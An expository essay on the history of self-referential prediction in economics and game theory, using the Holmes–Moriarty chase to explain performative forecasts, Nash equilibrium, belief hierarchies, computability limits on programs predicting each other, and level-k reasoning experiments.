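Suppose Morgenstern's institute forecasts the October price of wheat, and the price then turns out to be 220 minus 1.2 times the forecast (or zero, if that figure is negative). The price falls as the forecast rises because a high forecast persuades farmers to keep their wheat until October. A forecast of 90 produces a price of 112. If the institute corrects its forecast to 112, the price is 85.6, and if it tries 85.6, the price is about 117. Each correction misses by more than the forecast before it. But a forecast of 100 produces a price of 100.

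Such a forecast exists for many other reactions too. This can be seen in a square diagram with forecasts along the bottom and the resulting prices up the side, both from 0 to 220, and a diagonal where price equals forecast. At the left edge the forecast is 0 and the price can't be lower, so the curve of resulting prices starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 220 and the price can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below it. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal at some forecast, and that forecast comes true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of predictions that influence what they predict, gives this picture as the core of the 1950s results. The argument needs only a bounded price and a continuous reaction, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast changes the price as little as one likes.

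If people's reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some value, there may be no forecast that comes true once they know it. Suppose that all the farmers sell in August if the forecast for the October price is below 100, and that they all wait if it is 100 or more. Selling in August makes the October price 130 and waiting makes it 70, so every forecast is wrong.

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, applied the continuous case to elections in 1954. A published poll may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog, but a pollster who knows how many will switch at each figure can look for a figure that will match the result after it is published. Grunberg and Modigliani did the same for market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps to himself, from a public one. Palacio-Vera (2023),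 in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, quotes their conclusion that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions".

Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 paper has a clearer link to Morgenstern than Simon's does. Their reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), cites Morgenstern's *Wirtschaftsprognose* for the regress that had made correct public prediction seem impossible. Simon said that he had learned of the problem from Hayek, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). Palacio-Vera sees both 1954 papers as responses to the sociologist Robert Merton, who had written about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948.

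The reply to Buck also explains how the theorem deals with the regress. In the wheat example, an institute that knows how farmers react to forecasts can solve for the correct forecast, 100, before publishing anything. Buck thought that a forecaster could instead publish one corrected forecast after another and reach the right one if the series settled down, which Grunberg and Modigliani called a tempting mistake. In this example, the corrections move away from 100. Morgenstern had worried that farmers who knew the institute's methods would allow for its corrections in advance. But if the institute publishes the fixed point, farmers can know its methods, repeat the calculation and still find that they should believe the figure.

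Palacio-Vera points out, however, that the institute must know the whole reaction to its forecast, including how far people will believe it. If farmers' expectations gave equal weight to the forecast and their own guess of 80, the correct forecast would be 107.5 instead of 100.

The assumption of continuity has also drawn criticism from the cosmologist John Barrow. In *In short*, a letter to a newspaper, Barrow (1998) called the argument invalid because choices are discrete, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the general result behind Simon's proof, doesn't apply to them. Votes are indeed discrete, but in a large electorate this may hardly matter. If voters switch at different forecast figures, so that each step in the forecast changes the result by at most one vote, some forecast will be right to within one vote. The objection is serious when many people switch at the same figure, and it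 is decisive for definite choices by Holmes and Moriarty. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that markets can also lack a statistically correct public prediction, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo deals with the jumps by letting the forecaster choose at random, as von Neumann had let the players do. If the institute forecasts 99.9 or 100.1 with equal probability, the price is 130 after the first and 70 after the second, so forecasts and prices both average 100. He proves that an algorithm can use data to find forecasts that pass tests like this comparison of averages, without knowing the reaction in advance, as long as outcomes stay within bounds. But he also shows that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes, and in this example the institute is wrong by about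 30 every time.

Even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may not want to publish it. Suppose the probability that a bank fails is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the published probability, so a forecast of 0.5 is correct. If the forecaster's penalty is the square of his error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0, his penalty for this forecast is 0.25. If he announces that the bank will certainly fail, it fails with probability 0.9 and his average penalty is 0.1. The false forecast scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point.

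### Nash's theorem

Each player in a game reacts to a prediction of what the others will do, although no institute publishes that prediction. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the rest. Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize among their pure strategies, and he gave a second proof in 1951. In two-player zero-sum games the equilibria are von Neumann's solutions, but Nash's theorem also covers games in which the players' interests partly agree.

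In his 1950 dissertation, Nash connected equilibrium with prediction. He reasoned that if a theory makes a unique prediction about how rational players will act, they should be able to work it out themselves, and knowing it should not lead them to act against it. Morgenstern lacked such a theory of the Holmes–Moriarty chase in 1935.

Definite predictions of the chase have no fixed point. If each man replies to the station predicted for the other, the four possible predictions follow one another in the same endless circle as before. These predictions are the corners of a square, with Moriarty's probability of going to Dover along one side and Holmes's along the other, and mixed strategies fill in the rest. This matters because Brouwer's theorem, as stated in *Economic Networks* (2022), covers continuous rules that map a compact, convex region into itself. Compact here means bounded and including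 its edges, and convex means containing the straight line between any two of its points. The filled square has both properties, but the set of four corners is not convex.

Nash's 1951 proof uses a continuous rule that moves probability towards choices that would do better. Suppose both men choose where to go by tossing fair coins. Moriarty averages 37.5, but he would average 50 by always going to Dover, a gain of 12.5. The rule adds this gain to his probability of going to Dover, then divides both his probabilities by 1 plus the total gain so that they add up to 1. His probability of going to Dover becomes (0.5 + 12.5)/(1 + 12.5), or about 0.96. Holmes would also gain 12.5 by always going to Dover, so his probability of going there rises to about 0.96 too.

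By Brouwer's theorem, the rule leaves some point of the square fixed. At that point, neither man can gain by changing his probabilities. Each man uses at least one choice that brings no gain, because the choices he uses can't all do better than their average. If another choice did bring him a gain, the division would shrink the first choice's probability, and the point would move.

The chase has only one such point. If Moriarty's probability of going to Dover is above 0.6, Holmes does best by always getting off at Canterbury, but then Moriarty should always go to Canterbury too, which would make his probability of Dover 0. If it is below 0.6, Holmes does best by always going to Dover, but then Moriarty should always go there too, which would make the probability 1. Moriarty's probability must therefore be exactly 0.6, and he is willing to randomize between the two stations only if Holmes's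 probability of going to Dover is 0.4.

*Economic Networks* notes that Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that it is unique or stable. Applying Nash's rule a second time takes Holmes from 0.96 to about 0.01, so the rule doesn't describe how he might reach 0.4 by reasoning.

### Games in which the chain stops

The regress stops by itself when police guard the platform at Canterbury, or when Holmes and Watson want to meet. This table compares both cases with the chase. Moriarty gets −20 if he meets Holmes on the guarded platform. Holmes and Watson, who have lost each other, get 100 each if they choose the same station. Each pair of payoffs lists Moriarty's or Watson's first and Holmes's second.

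| Other man | Holmes | The chase | Canterbury guarded | Meeting Watson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dover | Dover | 100, −100 | 100, −100 | 100, 100 |
| Dover | Canterbury | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Canterbury | Canterbury | 100, −100 | −20, 20 | 100, 100 |
| Canterbury | Dover | −50, 50 | −50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Stable pairs of definite choices | | None | Dover and Canterbury | Both Dover, or both Canterbury |

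In the guarded game, Moriarty does better at Dover whatever Holmes does, so only Holmes needs to predict his opponent. If Holmes first imagines Moriarty waiting at Canterbury, he considers going to Dover, then sees that Moriarty will be there and settles on Canterbury. Moriarty can foresee this and still has no better choice than Dover.

When Holmes wants to meet Watson, the chain of predictions can stop in two places. If each expects the other at Dover, both are right, and the same is true of Canterbury. In a third equilibrium both toss coins, which is worse for both because they meet only half the time. They can't work out which equilibrium to expect by reasoning about each other's reasoning, but a telegram could settle it, as could a habit that each knows the other shares. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", as in a bank run, and people who do the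 opposite "hermits", such as drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded. The chain never stops for Holmes and Moriarty because Moriarty is a tracker and Holmes is a hermit.

A Nash equilibrium also assumes that the other player's strategy stays fixed while a player considers changing his own. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) drops this assumption for games in which players move in turn. In one example, if Peter refuses to deal with Mary, both get 0. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. On the usual reasoning she would cheat, so he refuses. But if Mary believes Peter predicts perfectly, she reasons that if she were going to cheat, he would have foreseen it and refused, leaving her with 0. So she cooperates, he trusts her, and their prediction is true and known to both. The argument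 depends on Peter's forecast varying with her decision, which is hard to justify if he made it beforehand by guessing. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) defines a similar equilibrium for simultaneous choices, but it doesn't always exist.

### All the levels at once

Fixed points show what the players could consistently expect, but not what they believe about each other. A full description of those beliefs would include Moriarty's belief about Holmes's station, his belief about what Holmes believes about Moriarty's station, and so on without end. Harsanyi faced this problem in 1967–68, when he studied players who don't know each other's payoffs. He solved it by giving each player a type, a label for everything that player believes. Each type comes with probabilities for what the other player is like, including the other player's type. In *The Power of Paradox* (2001), Brandenburger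 explains how types can also describe uncertainty about what the other player will do.

Four types are enough to write down the whole regress of the chase:

| Type | What he is sure of | His best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty 1 | He faces Holmes 1, who goes to Dover | Dover |
| Holmes 1 | He faces Moriarty 2, who waits at Canterbury | Dover |
| Moriarty 2 | He faces Holmes 2, who gets off at Canterbury | Canterbury |
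| Holmes 2 | He faces Moriarty 1, who goes on to Dover | Canterbury |

Doyle's ending pairs Moriarty 1 with Holmes 2. Moriarty goes on to Dover because he expects Holmes there, and he expects Holmes there because he thinks Holmes expects him at Canterbury. The chain of beliefs in the table goes round forever without a contradiction. Each man makes a best reply to his beliefs, is sure that the other does too, is sure that the other is sure of this, and so on at every level. But in every pairing of a Moriarty with a Holmes, exactly one is wrong about the other. Brandenburger stresses that a belief system describes what players believe, whether or not they are right. Morgenstern's contradiction therefore arises only if both men's beliefs must also be correct.

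The table contains only a few of the things that Holmes might believe. In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a system that includes every coherent hierarchy of beliefs, meaning every hierarchy whose levels don't conflict. If Moriarty thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Holmes will go to Dover, for example, his more detailed belief about Holmes's station and thoughts must also give Dover a 30 per cent chance. Each Moriarty type in the system corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities over Holmes's station and type, and the same holds for Holmes's types. The definition is circular, since each man's types are defined by the other's, but Mertens and Zamir proved that a solution exists. A type already covers every finite level, so nobody needs to add another level on top of the infinite chain.

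### What common reasoning excludes

In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently asked what players can conclude if all they know, apart from the game itself, is that both are rational, that both know this, and so on. They delete every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the other player's choice, then repeat the process with the remaining strategies until no more can be deleted. The strategies that survive are called rationalizable. In the guarded game, Canterbury is deleted for Moriarty, then Dover for Holmes, which leaves one outcome.

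In the chase, this procedure deletes nothing, because each station is a best reply to some belief about the other man's choice. All four outcomes are therefore consistent with both players being rational, however much they know about each other's rationality.

In *Anchoring Economic Predictions in Common Knowledge*, Guesnerie turns this kind of reasoning into a test for economic forecasts. He regards an equilibrium prediction as reasonable if people can derive it from common knowledge. Suppose there is no institute and the wheat price is 160 minus 0.6 times the price that farmers expect. The price can't exceed 160, so nobody expects more than that, and the price therefore can't fall below 64. Farmers who know this expect at least 64, so the price can't exceed 121.6. Repeating these steps narrows the range toward 100. With the earlier reaction, 220 minus 1.2 times the expected price, the same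 reasoning never narrows the range beyond 0 to 220. Both markets have a fixed point at 100, but farmers can reach it by reasoning about one another only in the first.

### What the players must know

Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger worked out in 1995 what an equilibrium requires beyond rationality. If each player is rational and knows what the others have chosen, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each player is making a best reply to what the others do. The chase has no equilibrium in definite choices, so Holmes and Moriarty cannot both be rational and know each other's choice, which is Morgenstern's impossibility result.

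Aumann and Brandenburger kept Aumann's reading of the probabilities in a mixed strategy as each player's conjecture about the other. In a two-player game, if each player knows the payoffs, the other's conjecture and that the other is rational, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Under these conditions in the chase, the only belief Moriarty can consistently hold about Holmes is 0.4, and the only one Holmes can consistently hold about Moriarty is 0.6.

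With two players, the result needs only a few levels of knowledge about each other, not the infinite chain. With three or more, the players must also start from the same prior probabilities, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. Even with two players, knowing the other's conjecture is a strong requirement. Moriarty must know the exact probabilities Holmes assigns to Moriarty's choices, though the two are on separate trains and each would like to mislead the other.

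### A belief that no type can hold

In a 2006 paper, Brandenburger and the logician H. Jerome Keisler found a limit to the belief systems themselves. Applied to the chase, their example is that Holmes believes that Moriarty assumes that Holmes believes that Moriarty's assumption is wrong. To assume something, in their sense, is to believe it and nothing else except what follows from it.

If Holmes believes that Moriarty's assumption is wrong, then what he takes Moriarty to assume is true, so he should not believe that it is wrong. If he doesn't believe that it is wrong, then what he takes Moriarty to assume is false, so he should. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no type of Holmes can hold the belief described. Brandenburger compares the paradox to Russell's, which Morgenstern had in mind in 1935.

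Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no belief system can contain every belief that its players could express in first-order logic, the standard language of "all", "some", "and" and "not". This is consistent with the work of Mertens and Zamir, whose system covers every coherent hierarchy of probabilities but not every statement about beliefs that such a language can express. The players can have a complete set of possible beliefs if the language is too weak to express the troublesome sentence.

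### Where the beliefs come from

A consistent hierarchy explains how two equals can act without reaching the end of the chain. Each man only needs to have a type and make the best reply to that type's beliefs. But the theory doesn't determine which of the four types Holmes is when he boards the train, or explain why he should be that type.

A common way to narrow the possibilities is to assume that both men started with the same prior probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since. The four types in the table can't arise under this assumption. Moriarty 1 is certain that he isn't facing Holmes 2, and Holmes 1 is certain that he isn't facing Moriarty 1, so a shared prior would have to give both of these pairings a probability of 0. The beliefs of Moriarty 2 and Holmes 2 rule out the other two pairings in the same way, which leaves none. Aumann proved in 1987 that a common prior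 and players who are always rational lead to a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on related private signals. In the chase, the only correlated equilibrium is von Neumann's solution, in which the two men choose their stations independently.

The common prior thus restores the 60/40 odds and ends the regress, but it assumes the kind of agreement that needed explaining. Two men who have never faced each other have no obvious source for that agreement. The theory also assumes that each man can work out what his beliefs imply, however long the calculation, even when it includes his opponent's calculation about him.

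## Why no program can predict and beat every other program (1965–2002)

A calculation that has to include the opponent's calculation may never finish. Philosophers encountered this problem in the 1960s while debating whether human behaviour is predictable. Game theorists took it up in the 1980s, when they began to model players as computer programs. A program is a finite text, so one can prove what it can and cannot compute about an opponent.

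### A chooser who does the opposite

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) imagined what he called a contrapredictive person, who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which alternative he picks. Holmes fits this definition if Moriarty acts on his predictions, because Holmes's payoff is −100 at a station Moriarty has predicted and at least 0 at one he hasn't.

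Suppose that everything Moriarty knows about Holmes implies that Holmes will go to Dover. Holmes knows what Moriarty knows and has time to draw the same conclusion before the train reaches Canterbury, so he gets off there. The conclusion was false, so some of Moriarty's information must have been false too. If all of it is true, it can't imply which station Holmes will choose. Wheat forecasts might at least be right as long as nobody heard them, but secrecy can't help Moriarty, because he can't derive a correct prediction in the first place.

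Scriven compared this result to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of axioms for arithmetic leaves some statement undecided, however one strengthens it. More information about Holmes would allow new predictions but also leave new choices that nobody could predict from it. Scriven added that a computer could easily be contrapredictive too, so the argument doesn't depend on anything special about people. He also concluded that, under certain conditions, only one god can be omniscient, presumably because two could set out to falsify each other's predictions, which is the same problem Morgenstern's demi-gods had.

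### Time to finish

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had tacitly assumed that the predictor and the chooser could both have enough time at once. They called this assumption the Compatibility Premise. The predictor needs enough time to finish his calculation, or the argument shows nothing about predictability. The chooser needs enough time to repeat that calculation and react to it.

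Suppose that predicting the other man takes one minute longer than he spends thinking. If Holmes thinks for 10 minutes, Moriarty needs 11 to predict him, and Holmes then needs 12 to predict Moriarty, so no pair of times is long enough for both. Both could have enough time if prediction allowed large shortcuts. If each man needed five minutes plus half the other's time, ten minutes each would do. But then Moriarty would have perfect information, make no mistakes, finish his calculation and still get the wrong answer. Lewis and Richardson took this as a reason to reject the premise that both men can have enough time.

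They also answered a common objection to Scriven, that the predictor could work out his prediction and then reverse it. Holmes can repeat all of Moriarty's reasoning, including any reversals, and act against the final result. But Holmes may not have time to do this. If only Moriarty finishes his reasoning, he catches Holmes. If Moriarty doesn't finish, he has to guess, and if Holmes doesn't finish either, both have to guess.

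The premise that both men can have enough time against each other is easy to confuse with two true statements: with enough time, Moriarty can predict any given Holmes, and with enough time, Holmes can evade any given Moriarty. The premise doesn't follow from them. Lewis and Richardson accepted that for every predictor there is some chooser it can't predict, but denied that there is one chooser whom no predictor can predict. Letting Holmes delay his decision for as long as he liked wouldn't make him such a chooser, because if Moriarty could do the same, neither would ever stop calculating.

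This makes one-sided foresight possible again in the chase. The man who can calculate for longer wins, and two equals with the same deadline can't both be sure of finishing their calculations.

### Players as programs

In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), the British economist Ken Binmore treated the players as Turing machines, the idealized computers with unlimited memory that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. In a passage that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano quote in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), he supposes that before the game the players exchange Gödel numbers, which encode their complete programs, so Moriarty has every detail of how Holmes decides.

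A computer can run any program whose text it has, so Moriarty can run a copy of Holmes's. But Holmes's program may begin by running Moriarty's, which begins by running Holmes's, and so on. Each copy has to wait for the copy inside it, and none ever produces a station. Binmore concluded that a machine can't "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". (Some later programs escape this endless nesting by stopping the simulation at random.)

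However, the loop rules out only one method. Rubinstein points out in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) that a program might find the best reply without first calculating the opponent's choice. For example, it might prove something about the opponent's program without running it. Showing that no method works against every opponent requires a more general argument.

### A program with access to its own text

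The argument uses a theorem that the American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. His recursion theorem implies that a programmer can always include an instruction that gives a program its own complete text. This looks impossible, because a text that quotes the whole of itself would have to be longer than itself. The solution is to include instructions for rebuilding the text instead of a full copy. Here is an example in English:

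Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself. A program can reproduce its own text in the same way and then use it as data. Rubinstein uses this method to construct a machine that recognises its own description.

### The diagonal argument for the chase

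Take any program for Holmes that reads Moriarty's program and always halts, which means that it stops with an answer, Dover or Canterbury, whatever it reads. Moriarty can use the following program, called the follower here:

1. Rebuild the follower's own text.
2. Run Holmes's program on that text.
3. Go to the station that Holmes's program gives.

Holmes's program always halts, so the second step ends and the follower halts too. The follower has calculated what Holmes will do against it, and it sends Moriarty to the same station. Moriarty gets 100, and Holmes has chosen the wrong station given where Moriarty is.

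This is a diagonal argument, which proves that no predictor is right in every case by constructing a case that does the opposite of what is predicted for it. Holmes's program implicitly predicts Moriarty's move, since Canterbury is a best reply only if Moriarty goes to Dover, and Dover only if Moriarty waits at Canterbury. The follower goes to the same station as Holmes, which makes either prediction false. So no program for Holmes that always halts can make a best reply to every program for Moriarty.

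The argument also applies to programs that make random choices. If Holmes's program halts whatever the random choices turn out to be, Moriarty can run it through every possible sequence of them and add up the probabilities for each station. He then goes to the station Holmes is more likely to choose, or to Dover if the two are equally likely.

| Holmes's probability of Dover | Moriarty's station | Holmes's average payoff | Holmes's payoff from the best reply to that station |
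|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Canterbury | −100 | 50 |
| 0.2 | Canterbury | −70 | 50 |
| 0.4 | Canterbury | −40 | 50 |
| 0.5 | Dover | −50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Dover | −80 | 0 |
| 1 | Dover | −100 | 0 |

The best reply is always a definite station, and Holmes goes there at most half the time, so whatever his probabilities, he averages at least 50 points less than he could have.

The same construction works against Moriarty. Holmes can use a program, the dodger, that rebuilds its own text, runs Moriarty's program on it and goes to the station that Moriarty's program does not choose. The dodger escapes every Moriarty program that always halts and makes a definite choice, and the follower catches every Holmes program that meets the same conditions. These results are consistent because neither the dodger nor the follower always halts; when they face each other, each runs the other forever.

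The follower must also run longer than the Holmes program it defeats. Lewis and Richardson's point about time therefore still applies, because Moriarty may not have those extra minutes on a train with a fixed timetable.

### Replacing one Holmes with another

Koppl and Rosser's *All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind* (2002) takes its title from Moriarty's remark to Holmes when he visits him in Baker Street. Holmes replies that his answer has then possibly crossed Moriarty's mind. When each man's choice depends on the other's in this way, a proof that replaces one Holmes program with another can go wrong, because Moriarty may choose differently against the new program.

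Suppose that Holmes's program gives Canterbury against the follower, so both men get off there. Holmes then switches to a program that differs only in giving Dover against the follower. If Moriarty still got off at Canterbury, Holmes would gain 150 points. But the follower reads the new program, runs it and sends Moriarty to Dover too. Holmes still gets −100, so the change hasn't helped him.

The replacement does work against a Moriarty program that contains a copy of the old Holmes program. Moriarty's program runs that copy whoever it faces, so Moriarty still waits at Canterbury while the new Holmes escapes to Dover. A proof that changes Holmes's program must therefore show that Moriarty's choice stays the same. The diagonal argument above doesn't need this step, because it leaves both programs unchanged and compares only the two stations open to Holmes.

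"Best reply" can thus mean the best station, given where Moriarty goes, or the best program, given the program Moriarty uses. The diagonal argument concerns the best station. For the best program, suppose Moriarty's program reads Holmes's and goes to the station with the higher expected payoff for Moriarty. Moriarty then in effect knows the odds that Holmes will choose each station, so Holmes's best always-halting program is von Neumann's random draw.

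### Programs that never stop

Holmes's program might still be running when the train leaves Canterbury. Rubinstein notes that the usual description of a game doesn't specify what happens in such cases, so he gives each player a default action, which the player takes if his program never produces a valid choice.

In the chase, the natural default for both men is Dover, because a passenger who hasn't decided stays on the train. If Holmes's program doesn't use chance, it either outputs a station or runs forever. If it outputs a station, Moriarty goes there too. If it runs forever, so does the follower, and both men arrive at Dover, where Moriarty catches Holmes. The follower is therefore a best reply to every Holmes program that doesn't use chance, including the dodger.

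But if Moriarty's special train stopped at Canterbury by default, Holmes would have the advantage. If neither man's calculation ended, Moriarty would stop at Canterbury and Holmes would go on to Dover. Rubinstein shows that both players can have programs that always make best replies if their default actions form a Nash equilibrium. In the chase, no pair of definite stations is an equilibrium, so at most one man can have such a program, and the default stations determine which.

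This success is limited. When the follower meets the dodger, it never determines Holmes's destination, and Moriarty wins only because of where the trains stop. Morgenstern joked in 1928 that the two men might think so hard that they never act, but a default assigns a payoff even to that outcome.

Fallenstein and colleagues add that a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will stop, wouldn't remove the difficulty. It doesn't answer such questions in general about programs that use the oracle themselves. (Their reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering some questions at random.)

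### A draw that doesn't depend on prediction

Von Neumann's solution still holds despite the diagonal argument. Holmes can use a program that ignores the text of Moriarty's program and chooses a ticket at random with von Neumann's odds. Even if Moriarty reads the whole program, he can average no more than 40. Moriarty can likewise guarantee himself an average of at least 40 against any Holmes program, including the dodger, by choosing at random with his own odds from von Neumann's solution.

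Neither program makes a best reply to every opponent, since neither exploits a foolish one. Under the theorem, Holmes can't fully exploit every possible opponent, but he can still protect himself against all of them.

The tickets must be unpredictable, however. Many programs produce "random" numbers by doing arithmetic on a starting number. If that number is in the text Holmes hands over, Moriarty can repeat the arithmetic, find the ticket and collect 100. Scriven proposed a quantum randomiser because he thought even dice are predictable in principle.

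Scriven believed that a chooser could also falsify statistical predictions. If someone predicts that he will do something *r* per cent of the time, he can do it 100 − *r* per cent of the time instead. This reversal changes nothing when *r* is 50. More importantly, Holmes may have no reason to make it. He wants to avoid Moriarty, and a correct forecast that he will go to Dover with probability 0.4 doesn't help Moriarty catch him. If Holmes changed that probability to 0.6 and Moriarty knew this, Moriarty could go to Dover every time and average a payoff of 60.

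### Opponents of a known kind

Prediction can also succeed if the opponent belongs to a restricted class. Suppose Holmes's program runs Moriarty's for up to a million steps. If Moriarty's program outputs a station in that time, Holmes gets off at the other one. Otherwise, he gets off at Canterbury. Holmes's program always halts, and it makes a best reply to every Moriarty program that outputs a station within a million steps.

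A slower Moriarty program can still defeat this Holmes program. It contains a copy of Holmes's program, so it can calculate that Holmes will run out of steps and get off at Canterbury, and it can send Moriarty there. If Holmes raises his limit to, say, ten million steps, he can run this Moriarty program to the end and escape to Dover. But a still slower program can then defeat the new Holmes. Each increase in computing time makes new predictions possible but leaves others impossible, much as Scriven had said about information.

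In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, Canning (1992) proved a general result of this kind for players whose algorithms are common knowledge. For many classes of games and opponents, some algorithm acts rationally, but each class requires its own, so no algorithm is rational in all of them. In one natural class, where players face only solvable games and opponents who also use rational algorithms, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

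In the game with police at Canterbury, a rational Moriarty goes to Dover whatever Holmes does, so a Holmes program that always chooses Canterbury makes a best reply to him. But if Moriarty uses the follower, he goes to Canterbury, meets the police and gets −20. Holmes gets 20, but he would have got 50 by going to Dover while Moriarty went to Canterbury, so his program fails to make a best reply to a Moriarty who harms himself. Every other Holmes program that always halts also fails against the follower, even though the regress of mutual prediction doesn't arise between rational players in this game. Failure against some possible opponent is therefore a weak objection to a program.

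Even a best reply to a fixed strategy can be hard to calculate. In a later paper, *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, Prasad (2009) found that best-reply functions may not be computable even in games with computable equilibria, although approximate equilibria and replies that allow for error are computable. For example, suppose Moriarty receives Holmes's probability of going to Dover one decimal place at a time, and it begins 0.3999 or 0.4000. He should go to Dover if the probability is above 0.4 and to Canterbury if it is below, but no fixed number of digits is always enough to tell. A small error hardly matters, though, because if the probability is within 0.0001 of 0.4, he loses at most 0.025 points on average by choosing the wrong station.

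Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, concluded that Turing machines cannot always provide and find best replies to one another in repeated games. Rubinstein doubts that results of this kind are the best argument for studying players with limited abilities. He thinks the more interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, machine size, and what a machine can compute and observe.

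## How many steps ahead people think (1953–2023)

People trying to outguess an opponent usually stop after a step or two, whereas programs that model each other can run forever. In the 1990s, experimental economists began to describe this human limit with level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. In *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2024), Schipper and Zhou trace the idea to Morgenstern's 1928 account of the chase.

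### The chase by levels

Suppose a level-0 player stays on his train, so both men go to Dover at level 0. Each later row of the table follows from the row above it.

| Level | Moriarty expects Holmes at | Moriarty goes to | Holmes expects Moriarty at | Holmes goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Dover | – | Dover |
| 1 | Dover | Dover | Dover | Canterbury |
| 2 | Canterbury | Canterbury | Dover | Canterbury |
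| 3 | Canterbury | Canterbury | Canterbury | Dover |
| 4 | Dover | Dover | Canterbury | Dover |
| 5 | Dover | Dover | Dover | Canterbury |

At level 4 each man makes the same choice as at level 0, and the choices repeat every four levels. Doyle's ending fits a level-1 Moriarty and a level-2 Holmes.

A player exactly one level deeper than his opponent always wins because he has predicted his opponent correctly. A player three levels deeper always loses because the choices repeat every four levels, which makes three levels deeper the same as one level shallower. If the players are equally deep or two levels apart, either can win. Against a level-1 Holmes, for example, Moriarty gets 0 at level 1, 100 at levels 2 and 3, and 0 again at levels 4 and 5, so extra thinking helps him only if he knows how far Holmes has thought.

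As with Morgenstern's levels of foresight, the two men can't both be right, because each is sure that the other stops exactly one level below him. In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy, a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels, but still doesn't expect an opponent at his own level or above. Schipper and Zhou extend the original model to games with several moves, where a player may see his opponent do something a level-1 player never would. He then assumes the opponent is at the highest level below his own that fits what he has seen.

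### Two thirds of the average

The chase is a poor measure of how many steps ahead people think, because level 1 and level 5 players make the same choice. In 1995 the German economist Rosemarie Nagel published an experiment in which players at each level would choose a different number. In groups of 15 to 18, each person wrote down a number from 0 to 100, and the prize went to whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average. If level 0 players pick at random, their average is 50. Level 1 players should then guess about 33, level 2 about 22 and level 3 about 15. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

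The average first guess was about 37 and the median was 33, and guesses clustered near 33 and 22. When Nagel changed the target to half the average, the first guesses averaged 27. Players at levels 1 and 2 would have guessed 25 and 12.5. Most people had apparently thought one or two steps ahead. They saw the results of earlier rounds, and over four rounds their guesses fell towards 0.

Stopping early wasn't necessarily a mistake. Two thirds of 37 is a little under 25, so a level-2 guess of 22 would have been close to the target, while someone who worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have missed badly. Readers of the *Financial Times*, who entered a version of the contest in 1997, averaged about 19, and the winning guess was 13. As in the chase, a good player had to judge how many steps ahead the others would think. But in Nagel's game deeper reasoning approaches the equilibrium,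 which it never does for Holmes and Moriarty.

Suppose Holmes and Moriarty are each equally likely to be a level-1 or level-2 player, and a level-0 player goes to Dover. Holmes gets off at Canterbury in either case, and Moriarty waits there half the time, so Moriarty's average payoff is 50, compared with 40 under von Neumann's solution. A level-3 Holmes would go on to Dover and lose an average of only 25.

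### Coins and boxes

Nagel's players all had the same aim. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001) tested a game closer to the chase, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. Each of 25 matchers chose Top or Bottom, and each of 25 evaders chose Left or Right. They played only once. Top matched Left, and Bottom matched Right. A match paid the matcher 80 cents and the evader 40 cents, and a mismatch paid the reverse. With these prizes, each group split almost evenly between its two options, as equilibrium requires.

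Goeree and Holt then raised the matcher's prize for Top and Left from 80 cents to $3.20. In equilibrium, this should not change how often matchers choose Top, because that frequency must keep the evaders indifferent between Left and Right, and the evaders' prizes are unchanged. The evaders should choose Left only one time in eight. Foster (2026) recounts in *Do Language Models Mix* that 96 per cent of the matchers chose Top, rather than the equilibrium 50 per cent.

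The evaders came much closer to the theory's prediction, with 16 per cent choosing Left. Against those evaders, Top earned a matcher about 85 cents on average and Bottom about 74, so the 96 per cent of matchers who chose Top had chosen well. The few evaders who chose Left did badly, averaging about 42 cents, while those who chose Right averaged 78.

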